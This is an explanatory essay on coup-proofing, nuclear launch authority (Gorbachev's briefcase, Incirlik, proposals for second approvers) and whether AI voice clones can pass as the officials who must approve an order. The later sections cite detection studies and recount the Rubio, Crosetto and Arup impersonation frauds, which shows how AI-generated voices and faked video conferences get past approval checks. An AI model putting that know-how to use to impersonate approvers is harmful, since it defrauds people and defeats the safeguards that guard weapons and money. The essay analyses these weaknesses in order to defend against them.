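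The stores also need guards who will resist, or help that can arrive in time. In Uganda in January 1971, soldiers overthrew President Milton Obote and brought Idi Amin to power. They got their guns after a corporal rammed an armoured vehicle into an armoury, according to Monitor's *How the 1971 overthrow of president Obote was hatched*. A unit that has secretly saved some of its training ammunition may not need the depot, at least for the first few hours of a coup.

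Making garrisons wait for ammunition endangers loyal troops, because a foreign army can overrun them while they wait. The arrangement therefore suits a country whose government fears a coup by its officers more than a foreign invasion.

### Armies that watch each other

Some rulers guard against coups by dividing the soldiers themselves. Quinlivan, then an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected their governments from coups. Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between 1949 and 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria had 15 successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad then took power and was still president when Quinlivan wrote.

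All three countries maintained a second army beside the regular one. Such a force has to be strong enough to fight disloyal units near the capital, but not to win a civil war, and it reports to the ruler without going through the defence ministry. In Saudi Arabia, the National Guard's main garrisons stand between the capital and the regular army's bases near the borders. A rebellious general would have to raise troops and get them past a force he does not command.

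The rulers also set up several security agencies that watched the army and one another. Iraq had learned the danger of relying on a single agency in 1973, when its only security chief, Nazim Kzar, came close to seizing power. One observer reported that Syria's President Asad gave most of his instructions in outgoing telephone calls and allowed only three or four security chiefs to ring him. That made it hard for a rival to get a message to him, but an officer who doubted an instruction would also have had trouble ringing back to confirm it.

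A parallel force can itself become a threat. When Asad fell ill in 1983, his brother Rifaat commanded the largest body of troops in Damascus and appeared to want the presidency. Asad brought in other special units, and the two sides confronted each other for weeks in early 1984. The standoff ended when the brothers met in person and Rifaat accepted Asad's authority.

### Do these measures work?

Using data from many countries and 16 case studies, De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who have parallel forces. This is mainly because some soldiers have an incentive to resist the coup, and less because the different forces find it harder to coordinate. The protection therefore depends on soldiers who might resist, and a ruler or plotter with automated forces might not need soldiers.

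Parallel forces do not seem to make officers less likely to attempt a coup. According to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), which summarises De Bruin's later book, regular soldiers may resent the rival force enough to attempt one. An attempt is also more likely to turn into a civil war when several armed forces are ready to fight. Powell's *Trading coups for civil war* (2014) likewise found that efforts to prevent coups tend to raise the risk of civil war.

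Niger's presidential guard put down a coup attempt in March 2021, two days before Mohamed Bazoum became president. In July 2023 the same guard, under the same commander, overthrew him. ADF Magazine reports that Bazoum had been cutting the guard from 2,000 members to about 700. Shrinking a dangerous guard can give it a motive to stage a coup before it loses its strength.

These effects are hard to measure because the rulers most at risk of a coup are also the most likely to create parallel forces. Powell cites a large study by Belkin and Schofer that found this pattern. A simple comparison could therefore make the forces look useless or harmful even when they helped. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, concludes that sophisticated coup-proofing measures give rulers more time but leave the general risk of a coup high. Ülgül and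 Demir's study of Turkey concludes that a country with a politically ambitious army needs several kinds of measure at once.

Researchers agree more readily that the measures weaken armies in war. Quinlivan points to Syria's attack on Israel in 1973. Syria had just received several hundred modern T-62 tanks, but gave them to units held in reserve, including the force that protected the president. The divisions that made the first assault had a careful plan and the advantage of surprise, but lacked the best equipment. In Iraq, the army's chief of staff later said that the Republican Guard, the country's parallel army, had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

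Talmadge argues that the damage is greater, because the skills that help an army win wars also make it more dangerous to its own government. Quinlivan had claimed that these governments encourage technical expertise, since well-trained officers understand how risky a coup would be and plan so carefully that the security services are more likely to catch them. Talmadge finds that governments afraid of coups often discourage expertise, and may even punish officers for competence. She tested her theory by comparing North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Two countries are too few to settle the disagreement, and the three that Quinlivan studied may have behaved differently.

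The table sets out some of the measures Talmadge describes.

| Measure | What it makes harder for plotters | What it costs in war |
|---|---|---|
| Banning live-fire exercises | Getting weapons and ammunition into position under cover of training | Soldiers go into battle without realistic practice |
| Keeping exercises small and away from the capital | Gathering several units within reach of the government | Large formations never learn to fight together |
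| Requiring headquarters to approve even minor decisions | Ordering troops against the government before its leaders notice | Units react slowly when the enemy does something unexpected |
| Moving commanders often | Building personal loyalty among the troops | Officers and soldiers hardly know each other |
| Restricting communication between units | Recruiting officers elsewhere | Units cannot warn or support one another |

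The measure in the third row resembles the depot officer's confirming call, but applies to every order. Talmadge's examples of forces that accepted such drawbacks include Argentina's army under military rule and the Soviet army between 1937 and 1941. The Soviet case also shows that governments can later loosen such controls, as Stalin did with some of them once the German invasion had become the greater danger.

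### A nuclear device in Algeria

When the generals seized Algiers in 1961, France had a nuclear device at its test site in the Algerian Sahara, where the rebels might have taken control. French technicians detonated it on 25 April, as the coup was collapsing, in a test codenamed Gerboise verte.

France had already been preparing the test, and accounts differ on whether the coup determined its date. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) leaves open whether France brought the test forward to keep the material from the rebels. But Cockpit DZ, an Algerian website, quotes Yves Rocard, a physicist who worked on the French bomb, as saying that the team ignored basic weather precautions because the aim was to rid the site of any atomic bomb. According to another account, Challe had asked the general in charge of the tests to keep the device for the rebels instead of exploding it.

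The device was an experiment on a tower, so the rebels would probably have had great difficulty using it as a weapon, but they could still have bargained with it. If Rocard was right, the French government doubted that it could keep custody of the device, and destroyed it in a test with little scientific value so that it no longer had to be guarded.

### Gorbachev's briefcase

In August 1991, coup plotters cut off Gorbachev, who had authority over thousands of nuclear weapons, while he was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Nine officers were there with him to look after his "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorising nuclear use. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, Tsypkin (2004) translates evidence that Russian prosecutors collected from these officers.

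At 4.32 pm on 18 August, all the main communications in the officers' duty room went dead. Vladimir Kirillov, the senior officer on watch, called the local exchange by radio telephone. He was told that it could not reach anybody, and it soon stopped answering. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told Kirillov that communications would be off for 24 hours and that the president knew all about it. Kirillov tried the direct line to Gorbachev, whose house was about 100 metres away, but that was dead too. The guards told him they did not know what was happening.

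Kirillov responded to a suspicious claim as a careful officer should, by trying one channel after another. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the government's communications and controlled access to the residence, and its head was among the plotters. The result was a deliberate common-cause failure, because one organisation could close every channel the officers had to their president and their commanders.

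Kirillov's superiors in Moscow were told that a rockslide had damaged the cable. On 19 August they ordered the officers back to Moscow, and a plane took them there that evening with the briefcase, its memory having been erased. According to a popular account in Russian Life (2016), Gorbachev's chief of staff took the briefcase away on 18 August, but this conflicts with the officers' own evidence.

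Sources also disagree about what the Soviet Union could have launched while Gorbachev was cut off. The colonel responsible for the president's terminal testified that the whole control system was disabled without it. Yuri Maslyukov, who oversaw the defence industry, said that the General Staff, the military's central command, could have launched a retaliatory strike without the president. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button* reports that Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor in the case, similarly concluded that the briefcase was not essential and that the army's top generals and the KGB had really held control.

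The plotters do not seem to have gained control of the weapons. The defence minister was one of them and had his own briefcase, but operators in Moscow deactivated it, along with the one belonging to the chief of the General Staff. Gennady Yanaev, the vice-president whom the plotters had put forward as leader, apparently never received one. The commanders of the rocket forces, navy and air force doubted that the coup would succeed. According to sources Tsypkin considers well informed, the three agreed to stop the plotters from sending orders to the nuclear forces. Technical barriers helped, and so did the commanders' doubts about the coup, which are the kind of judgement Singh describes.

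Tsypkin lists the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, as a supporter of the coup. The Los Angeles Times (1991) also reported this but later printed a correction stating that nobody had established it. Gorbachev said that Moiseyev had not supported the coup. US senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September and was not reassured by the answer, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

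Yeltsin later split up the KGB and moved the president's bodyguards and the government's communications into separate agencies. Vladimir Putin returned several functions to the main security service but kept bodyguards, communications and bunkers outside it. This separation removed the main weakness of August 1991, when one service could cut a president's telephones and stop his officers at the gate. But Putin put communications under the same protection service as the bodyguards, so a disloyal head of that service might still control both.

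### Incirlik, 2016

The failed coup in Turkey involved Incirlik, an air base in the south of the country. Outside experts estimated at the time that about 50 American nuclear bombs were in underground vaults there, though the United States does not confirm where it keeps such weapons. Tanker aircraft from the base had refuelled fighters that the plotters were flying, and police arrested the base's Turkish commander on suspicion of taking part.

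The Turkish authorities closed the airspace around Incirlik and cut off its mains electricity, so the base ran on generators for about a week. There is no public evidence that anyone tried to reach the bombs. Some American analysts nevertheless argued for removing them, while others thought the vaults, coded locks and American guards were enough protection.

The bombs at Incirlik were in American custody, and their locks would have kept a rebel officer from simply loading one onto an aircraft and using it. But locks and guards mainly give help time to arrive. Reinforcements would have needed permission to use Turkish airspace or roads, and during a longer struggle for power it might have been unclear who could grant it.

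## Should a head of state also need someone else's approval?

The coded locks on the bombs at Incirlik were an obstacle to a rebel Turkish officer, but not to the American president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone's agreement. Most checks on releasing weapons similarly make subordinates follow the leader's orders but don't limit what the leader can order.

The American president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. After the bombing of Nagasaki, the armed forces planned to use a third bomb on 19 August 1945. President Truman told them not to use another without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons 2025, *A Sobering Duty*), and the National Security Council wrote the president's sole authority into policy in September 1948. Officials expected generals to be more willing than politicians to use the bomb. The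 historian Alex Wellerstein, in his paper for the Nautilus Institute, thinks they were probably right until at least the 1960s, because presidents several times resisted more warlike military advice. The president was, in effect, the second person who had to approve what the generals proposed, but no one else had to approve the president's own decision.

### Major Hering's question

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The codes he was learning to check carried no information about the president's state of mind. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

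The Air Force had a serious argument that a justified retaliation might fail if each launch crew formed its own opinion of the president. Wellerstein accepts that most people would not want an officer in a silo to make this judgement, but he asks who should make it instead. The usual answer is that somebody senior would surely refuse an insane order. Wellerstein argues that if people are relying on that refusal, the government should say openly who may refuse.

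The president's sanity is also a poor test of an order. Mental illness is often subtle, Wellerstein points out, and a healthy president can make a terrible decision in a crisis or on the advice of belligerent aides. Most proposals for reform are therefore based on whether other people agree with the order or whether it is lawful, rather than on the president's mental health.

### Who would have to agree?

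*Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (Betts and Waxman, 2017) proposes requiring two certifications for first use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons before an enemy has used them. The defence secretary would certify that the order really came from the president, and the attorney general, the government's chief lawyer, would certify that it was legal. Either official could delegate this. The requirement would not apply during an enemy attack, though the proposal doesn't say who would decide that an attack was under way.

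Betts and Waxman argue that the certificates would strengthen the president's authority as well as limit it. Officers might refuse a proper order for a first strike because they doubted it was real or thought it immoral, and the certificates would give them grounds to obey. If a certificate were missing, they could legally justify refusing. The extra officials might also catch a false order from hackers or a rogue military aide.

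How much this would prevent depends on what "legal" means. In Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Bruce Blair described a demanding version, in which the attorney general would have to certify that the strike was proportionate and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would suffice. Wellerstein is sceptical of legal tests. The United States has drawn up very large nuclear war plans while saying that they comply with the laws of war, so a rash strike might also pass a legal test.

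Lewis and Tertrais would leave the decision with the president, but have Congress require the president to confer first with at least the vice-president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, time and circumstances permitting. None of them could block the order. According to Kos and Gibbons, an emergency conference would come before an order in practice anyway, so the requirement would mainly make it harder for a hurried president to leave people out.

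Other proposals give a veto to Congress or to people in the line of succession. Wellerstein compares several, including a bill by Congressman Ron Dellums and another by Congressman Ted Lieu and Senator Ed Markey. He also compares a plan by Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, and one by the arms-control specialists Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter. The table also includes *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025*, a bill now before the U.S. Congress.

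| Proposal | What must happen before a launch | When the requirement does not apply | Could the president dismiss the people involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dellums, 1972 | Congress authorises it | When others have used nuclear weapons | No |
| Stone, 1975 | A majority of a committee of congressional leaders agrees | Outside first use | No |
| Markey and Lieu, since 2017 | Congress declares war and expressly authorises the strike | Once two senior defence officials confirm a nuclear strike on the US or an ally | No |
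| Gronlund, Wright and Fetter | The next two people in the line of succession agree | If the president cannot reach them in a reasonable time | No |
| Betts and Waxman | The defence secretary and attorney general certify the order | Under enemy attack | Yes |
| First-Strike Security Act | The defence secretary certifies to congressional leaders that the decision is valid and legal | In a declared war, after a nuclear attack, or on warning of a missile | Yes |
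| Lewis and Tertrais | The president consults three officials, who have no veto | If there is no time | Not the vice-president |

The last column matters because a president can replace a cabinet member who refuses to sign. In October 1973, President Nixon's attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and his deputy also refused. The next official in line carried out the order the same evening. A certificate from the cabinet might therefore delay a determined president by only a few hours, though that could be enough time for Congress or the rest of the cabinet to act.

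Congress is harder to push aside, but also much harder to consult. Wellerstein warns that just asking it to approve a nuclear strike could set off an international crisis. He doubts that anyone behind the congressional bills expects Congress ever to approve a strike, so the bills would in effect ban first use. Individual members of Congress have also often been more bellicose than the president.

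### What Congress has done

In 1972, the Senate rejected a limit on first use by 68 votes to 10, according to Robert Singh's *Unchecked and Unbalanced?* (2018). Markey and Lieu's bill, introduced in 2017, attracted 81 co-sponsors in the House of Representatives, all but one of them Democrats, and 13 in the Senate. The January 2025 version had only 26 in the House and 7 in the Senate by early 2026, and no hearings, according to a Common Dreams opinion article, *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button*. The First-Strike Security Act went to two House committees in May 2025. Neither of these 2025 bills appears to have gone any further.

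The wording of these bills shows how hard it is to define first use. Markey also drafted an amendment in the U.S. Senate (2025) that treats a strike as first use unless the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed that a nuclear strike has already taken place. A president who launched while enemy missiles were still in the air might therefore need a declaration of war. The First-Strike Security Act has the opposite problem. It exempts a strike when early-warning systems detect a missile heading for the territory of the United States or certain allies, and it does not require the missile to be nuclear. Read literally, the act would lift its requirement if a single conventional missile were heading for South Korea.

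The war with Iran made the issue more urgent in 2026. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, called on Congress and senior officials to prevent the use of nuclear weapons in the war. Common Dreams' *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* reported that in October more than 200 organisations asked Congress to state that it did not authorise such use. President Trump had said on 15 October that he would not use nuclear weapons against Iran, but the groups pointed to earlier threats.

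Congress had already struggled to restrain the conventional war. In June the House voted 215 to 208 and the Senate 50 to 48 to withdraw American troops, but the resolution lacked the force of law and the fighting continued, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026). A binding limit on nuclear use would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The annual defence bill might have included such a limit, but it was stalled in the Senate in late October, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. All pending bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

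A law might also face a challenge in court. Robert Singh notes that an earlier American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, let Congress direct military operations, and that the drafters of the present one left this power out. He infers that it belongs to the president. Other scholars hold that Congress can set rules for the armed forces on any military matter, including nuclear weapons. Wellerstein adds that no statute specifies who may order nuclear use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the president responsible for transferring weapons from civilian to military custody, but did not specify who could order their use.

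### Retaliation and first use

Peter Feaver distinguishes between cases in which the military wakes up the president because an attack seems to be on its way and cases in which the president wakes up the military after deciding to launch one. The arguments for sole authority are much stronger in the first case.

The most familiar objection to requiring someone else's approval is that it takes time. With missiles in flight, a president may have less than ten minutes to decide. Suppose, for illustration, that the president needs two other people to agree, and that the command centre has an 80% chance of reaching each of them in time. If the chances are independent, it will reach both only 64% of the time, so a strict rule would block more than a third of retaliatory orders. This is why nearly every proposal exempts retaliation or includes a fallback.

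Before a first strike, the president usually chooses the moment, so waiting a few hours to find two people does little harm. The harder case is when the president believes an enemy is about to launch and wants to destroy the missiles on the ground, which would be first use but also urgent. Whitlark (2019), in *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, argues that speed and secrecy matter in such decisions and that involving Congress would threaten both. This is a persuasive objection to requiring a vote of 535 legislators, but a much weaker one to requiring approval from two officials who would probably already be in the room.

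If a second approver wrongly blocks a first strike, the country still has its conventional forces and can still retaliate, but if nobody blocks a mistaken one, the president starts a nuclear war. In the always/never dilemma, "never" should therefore count for more before a first strike than once an enemy attack has begun.

Haste is dangerous in retaliation too, because the warning may be false. In *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Blair wanted both to restrain unprovoked first use and to stop presidents from being pushed into hurried retaliation. He proposed giving up land-based missiles, which an enemy could destroy in their silos, and relying on forces that could survive an attack and respond later. Presidents would then be under less pressure to launch at once, leaving time for a second person to approve even retaliation. But this would require rebuilding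 the arsenal and its communications, whereas requiring a second approval only for first use would need just a change in procedure.

If retaliation needed two signatures, an enemy could try to prevent it by killing either signatory. Wellerstein proposes a rule that reverts to one person under conditions fixed in advance, which removes most of the incentive to do so. Sole authority has the same weakness, since an enemy can kill a president, and the United States deals with it through a line of succession. When a country is considering a first strike, no nuclear attack has disrupted its government, so there is normally time to replace an approver who has died or fallen ill.

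Civilian control is a good reason to keep the decision away from generals, for both retaliation and first use, but it doesn't justify giving the decision to a single civilian. Wellerstein observes that a rule could require two civilians to agree, and that the present arrangement may be worse for civilian control because it leaves military disobedience as the last protection against a reckless order. That protection would disappear if machines carried out the order.

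*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, argues from the record that the system has helped to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record is reassuring about deterrence, but it offers little evidence about a reckless first strike, because no president since Truman has ordered a nuclear strike.

### Would enemies take a shared decision less seriously?

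Whitlark's main objection is that an enemy who saw the president waiting for permission would doubt American threats, and allies might doubt them too. The United States has long kept open the option of using nuclear weapons first to defend its allies, and some of them might consider building their own if that promise looked weaker. This is the best argument for sole authority over first use, because it does not depend on saving a few minutes. Robert Singh also worries less about delay than about a public deadlock, but he concludes that requiring agreement within the executive branch would be an improvement. An expert group at CSIS, a Washington research organisation, found that concerns about delay and credibility could not easily be overcome, and preferred to educate politicians and the public about the existing system.

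Lewis and Tertrais looked for this effect in the nine nuclear-armed states and found no evidence that potential adversaries regard collective systems as less credible. This is some evidence against the objection, which predicts that states with such systems would have trouble deterring their enemies. But it is only an absence of evidence from a handful of countries, and in some of those a prime minister may have the legal power to decide alone. They also mention NATO, whose members must all agree before the alliance uses nuclear weapons. It is a weak example because the United States, Britain and France can each still act independently, and an enemy would take that into account.

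Whitlark offers no evidence of enemies' perceptions either. An enemy deciding whether to attack presumably cares most about whether retaliation would follow, and most of the proposals leave the decision to retaliate with the president.

### When the second person becomes a rival

Someone who can hold up a president's order gains some power over the weapons. According to Nichols in *The President's Weapon*, Charles Rose recalled that Nixon, facing impeachment in the summer of 1974, told him and another member of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes millions of people would be dead.

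James Schlesinger, Nixon's defence secretary, later said he had told military commanders to check with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, before carrying out a nuclear order from the president. This account rests on recollection, as no written instruction is publicly known, and Nixon never gave an order that would have shown whether commanders would follow Schlesinger's instruction. Whitlark accepts that officials stepped in, but describes their legal authority to do so as questionable.

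If Schlesinger remembered correctly, he and Kissinger had secretly acquired a veto that no law gave them. That may have made an impulsive strike less likely. But if the Soviet Union had attacked that week, commanders might have lost time trying to reach the defence secretary. A less scrupulous secretary could also have used the same instruction to take control of the arsenal.

General Mark Milley's actions in January 2021 are better documented. Two days after the attack on the US Capitol, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi spoke to him by telephone about the president's control of nuclear weapons. Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described his role as part of a "chain of communication". Kos and Gibbons report that he gave this explanation during the call, whereas the Congressional Research Service attributes it to a memorandum he gave Congress that September.

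Accounts differ on what Milley told his officers. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported in a 2021 book that he instructed senior officers not to act on a launch order unless he was involved. Milley told the Senate that he had gone over existing procedures with his staff and had not tried to insert himself into the chain of command. *Make Us Safer and Curb the Imperial Presidency* calls the reported actions "high-stakes improvisation". Both accounts could describe the same meeting. The procedures already gave the chairman a place in the conference, so he could properly say that an order bypassing him would be irregular. But if officers came away believing that they had to wait for his agreement, he would have had a veto in practice.

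With a formal rule, everyone would at least know in advance who can stop an order. The rule should also prevent that person from starting a launch. Wellerstein describes a reading of the Russian system in which the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase, and any two of them can authorise a strike. If that reading is right, the minister and the chief could launch without the president. Two-of-three approval suits a depot that has to keep working when one officer is ill, but at the top of a government it could give two subordinates control of the weapons.

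The two approvals must also come from different people. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but the same man leads both. Israel may avoid this problem. According to Wellerstein, recent information suggests that its prime minister and defence minister must both consent to nuclear use, and that when one politician holds both posts, as has often happened, another minister takes the second role.

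## Can an AI system pass as the person who must approve?

Any rule that names approvers, whether at a depot or at the top of a government, works only if whoever receives an approval can tell who gave it. People have often relied on recognising a familiar voice. AI software can now use a short recording of a person to produce a voice clone, which is computer-generated speech that imitates them.

### What an approval rests on

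Suppose the depot officer reaches somebody who claims to be the general. The officer might recognise the general's voice or face, ask for something only the general should know, ask for proof that the person has a particular object (such as a code card), or insist on meeting in person.

AI most weakens checks that rely on recognising a person's voice or face. Software can imitate either from recordings, and people senior enough to release weapons often give speeches and interviews that supply them.

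Shared knowledge holds up better if it is secret, since nobody can work out a random password from a general's speeches. But people also trust callers who know the right names, dates and recent meetings, and an AI system can collect much of that from public sources or by asking for it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which an automated telephone system got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

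Checks that require a physical object are even harder to pass by imitation. An AI system that sounded exactly like the American president would still fail the command centre's challenge, because it would not have the code on the president's card. But if an impostor had the card, senior officials on the call might not detect a good imitation of the president's voice.

Meeting in person defeats a voice clone, but it is often too slow for an urgent order. It also does not help if an AI system has already deceived or persuaded the real general.

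### Does it sound like the general?

The officer wants to know whether the caller is the general. Researchers more often test whether listeners can tell a machine from a human, which is slightly different because a cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the general.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people living in the United States. In one experiment, 304 listeners heard pairs of short clips and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely matched two different people with similar voices, so they were not simply answering "same" to every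 pair.

*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) set a harder test, in which 1,290 listeners compared interview and podcast recordings of 100 American public figures with other recordings, clones and blends of two voices, making almost 125,000 judgements. The listeners accepted a clone as the person it copied 59% of the time, but they accepted two genuine recordings of the same person, made on different occasions, only 69% of the time. Differences in microphone, room and mood probably account for many of the rejections of genuine pairs, since listeners accepted 91% of pairs when both clips came from a single recording.

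These figures give a rough idea of what a familiar-sounding voice is worth as evidence. Suppose that the officer starts out 90% sure that a call is genuine, and that the only alternative is a clone. (The 90% is illustrative.) If the voice sounds right, the probability that the call is genuine becomes:

(0.9 × 0.69) ÷ (0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.59) ≈ 0.91, or 91%

The officer learns almost nothing from hearing the right voice if the alternative is a clone. If the alternative is a different person of the same sex, with a similar accent and age, speaking naturally, a voice that sounds right would raise the probability to 96%, because listeners accepted such a person as the original speaker only 26% of the time. Listening for the right voice is therefore still a reasonable defence against an ordinary stranger.

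An officer who has worked for the general for years might do better than Tang and Groh's listeners. In 78% of the judgements, those listeners could not pick the speaker's name from a list of four, and earlier research suggests that people match familiar voices more accurately. But a depot officer may have met the general only once. An officer on a live call could also question the speaker, which the listeners could not do because they heard recordings.

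### Does it sound human?

Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people to judge single clips as real or AI-generated. Participants correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) played 40 real voices and their clones to 50 people in Britain, who judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time. This small difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the clips, which may have made the real speakers sound less human than they would on the telephone.

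*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) describes an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 speech systems, not all of them built for cloning. Players spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost as many as in a similar game in 2021. They spotted only 61.3% of the fakes made with commercial services, which are the easiest for an impostor to use.

| Study | Listeners | What they had to judge | Accepted the fake | Rejected the real voice |
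|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | Same person or not | About 80% | Rarely |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | Same person or not | 59% | 31% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | Real or AI | 39% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | Human or AI | 58% | 38% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | Real or fake | 29% (39% for commercial systems) | 36% |

The last two columns are best read together, because a listener who accepts every voice as human will never reject a real one. Lavan's listeners tended to answer "human" and accepted the clones almost as often as the real voices.

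People who keep hearing good fakes seem to start doubting real voices too, which is at least as worrying for a depot. Müller and Choong's players judged 72.7% of real recordings to be real in 2021, but only 64.1% in the newer game. The games used different material, which may explain part of the fall, but Lavan and colleagues saw a similar effect with identical recordings. Their listeners called the 40 real voices human 81% of the time when the other clips were generic computer voices, and 62% of the time when they were clones.

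Training might help a little. The players learned after each clip whether they had been right, and accuracy rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% among those who had played more than 15. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds.

In a study that used the opening lines of scam calls, Bhatti and colleagues found that listeners got only 37.5% of their answers right, worse than guessing. The study had only 22 listeners and 16 clips, and its artificial voices were generic, so the figure means little. The listeners relied heavily on pauses, filler words and emotion, all of which the artificial voices could reproduce, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong. What a speaker is talking about may also matter. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which college students' judgements varied when the material had political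 connotations. An officer who already expects an order might likewise be more likely to believe the voice that gives it.

### Can software tell the difference?

Müller and Choong ran their own detector on the same clips, and it was right 94.5% of the time. It did less well on speech from systems built like language models, at 83.7%. (Müller is affiliated with Resemble AI, which sells both artificial voices and detectors.)

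Some newer detectors are almost perfect on clean recordings. In *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report the October 2026 results of 28 detectors on 4,524 clips, half of them real. Their company made the two joint winners, which were both 99.93% accurate, but a separate organisation, Podonos, held the answers and did the scoring. The least accurate detector was right 47.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

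Detectors with middling scores can fail in opposite ways. Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes but rarely flagged real speech as fake. Reality Defender's missed only 3.6% of the fakes it assessed but flagged 53.7% of the real speech.

False alarms are a particular problem because genuine calls greatly outnumber forged ones. Suppose a depot receives 1,000 proper orders a year and confirms each by telephone. A detector that flags 0.1% of real speech, as the two winners did, would flag about one genuine call a year. The detector ranked thirteenth flagged 6.2%, so it would raise about 62 false alarms. If the depot also received one forged call that year, staff would probably have learned to ignore the warnings by then.

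Real calls are also harder to judge than studio recordings. Podonos has released telephone-quality versions of its clips, but as of the October results it had published no scores for them. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that most detectors are designed to analyse a complete recording, whereas a call arrives a little at a time. It also cites detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard test but no better than chance on unfamiliar material.

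Even so, a detector may be a better second checker than another person. Müller and Choong cite evidence that people and detectors make different mistakes. Two officers listening to the same call are likely to be fooled by the same convincing fake voice, but a detector might catch it.

### Three impersonations

In mid-June 2025, somebody opened an account on the messaging service Signal in the name of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two of them, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. A voicemail suits an impostor because the listener cannot ask questions, but it also gives the listener time to check. An official told the Associated Press that the hoaxes had been unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated"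 (Lee, 2025, *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*).

Lee also describes an earlier impersonation of Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, and so knew who she might plausibly call. The calls did not come from her number.

An impersonator of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, was more successful. In early February 2025, callers posing as ministry officials rang some of Italy's richest people from what appeared to be government numbers in Rome, then handed over to a man who claimed to be Crosetto. He asked for about €1 million to free journalists kidnapped in the Middle East and said the government could not be seen to be involved, which gave his listeners a reason not to check with it. The story was also topical, because Italy had just secured a journalist's release from prison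 in Tehran.

*Italian Police Freeze Cash From AI-Voice Scam That Targeted Business Leaders* (Nath, 2025) reported that only Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, is believed to have paid. "It all seemed real," Moratti told a newspaper. Police later froze nearly €1 million in a Dutch bank account, and ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reported that two people were under investigation.

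The fraud was discovered because people contacted the real minister. *Scammers clone Italian defence minister's voice with AI in ransom scheme* (D'Alessandro, 2025) reports that a friend asked Crosetto why his secretary had rung for a mobile number. Crosetto checked with his staff and found that nobody had. A businessman also contacted him, but only after sending money that he would have kept if he had checked with the minister first.

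The costliest of the three frauds took place in early 2024, when an employee of the British design firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He had been suspicious beforehand, but the meeting reassured him. He made 15 transfers totalling $25.6 million and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office (Prakash, 2024, *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm*).

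The Hong Kong Government described the conference as pre-recorded. A police officer quoted in *Deepfake scam video cost company $26M* said that everyone on the call except the victim was fake, and that the videos involved no dialogue with him. A single question might therefore have exposed them, but that test may no longer be reliable. D'Alessandro reports that it is unclear whether the false Crosetto was a recording or a man using software to alter his voice as he spoke.

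None of these impostors appears to have asked for a weapon. The Italian targets included members of the Beretta family, known for making firearms, but the callers wanted money. The cases cannot show whether an impostor could get rockets out of a depot, because that normally requires paperwork, keys and a second person, whereas a rich businessman can send a million euros on his own authority. They also do not show how often impersonation works, because the public hears only about attempts that somebody noticed.

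### Several approvers from one source

The same fraudsters had faked all the colleagues the employee in Hong Kong saw on the screen. A check that counted faces would have recorded several approvals, although no real colleague had given any. This is an extreme common-cause failure, because every approver was false for the same reason.

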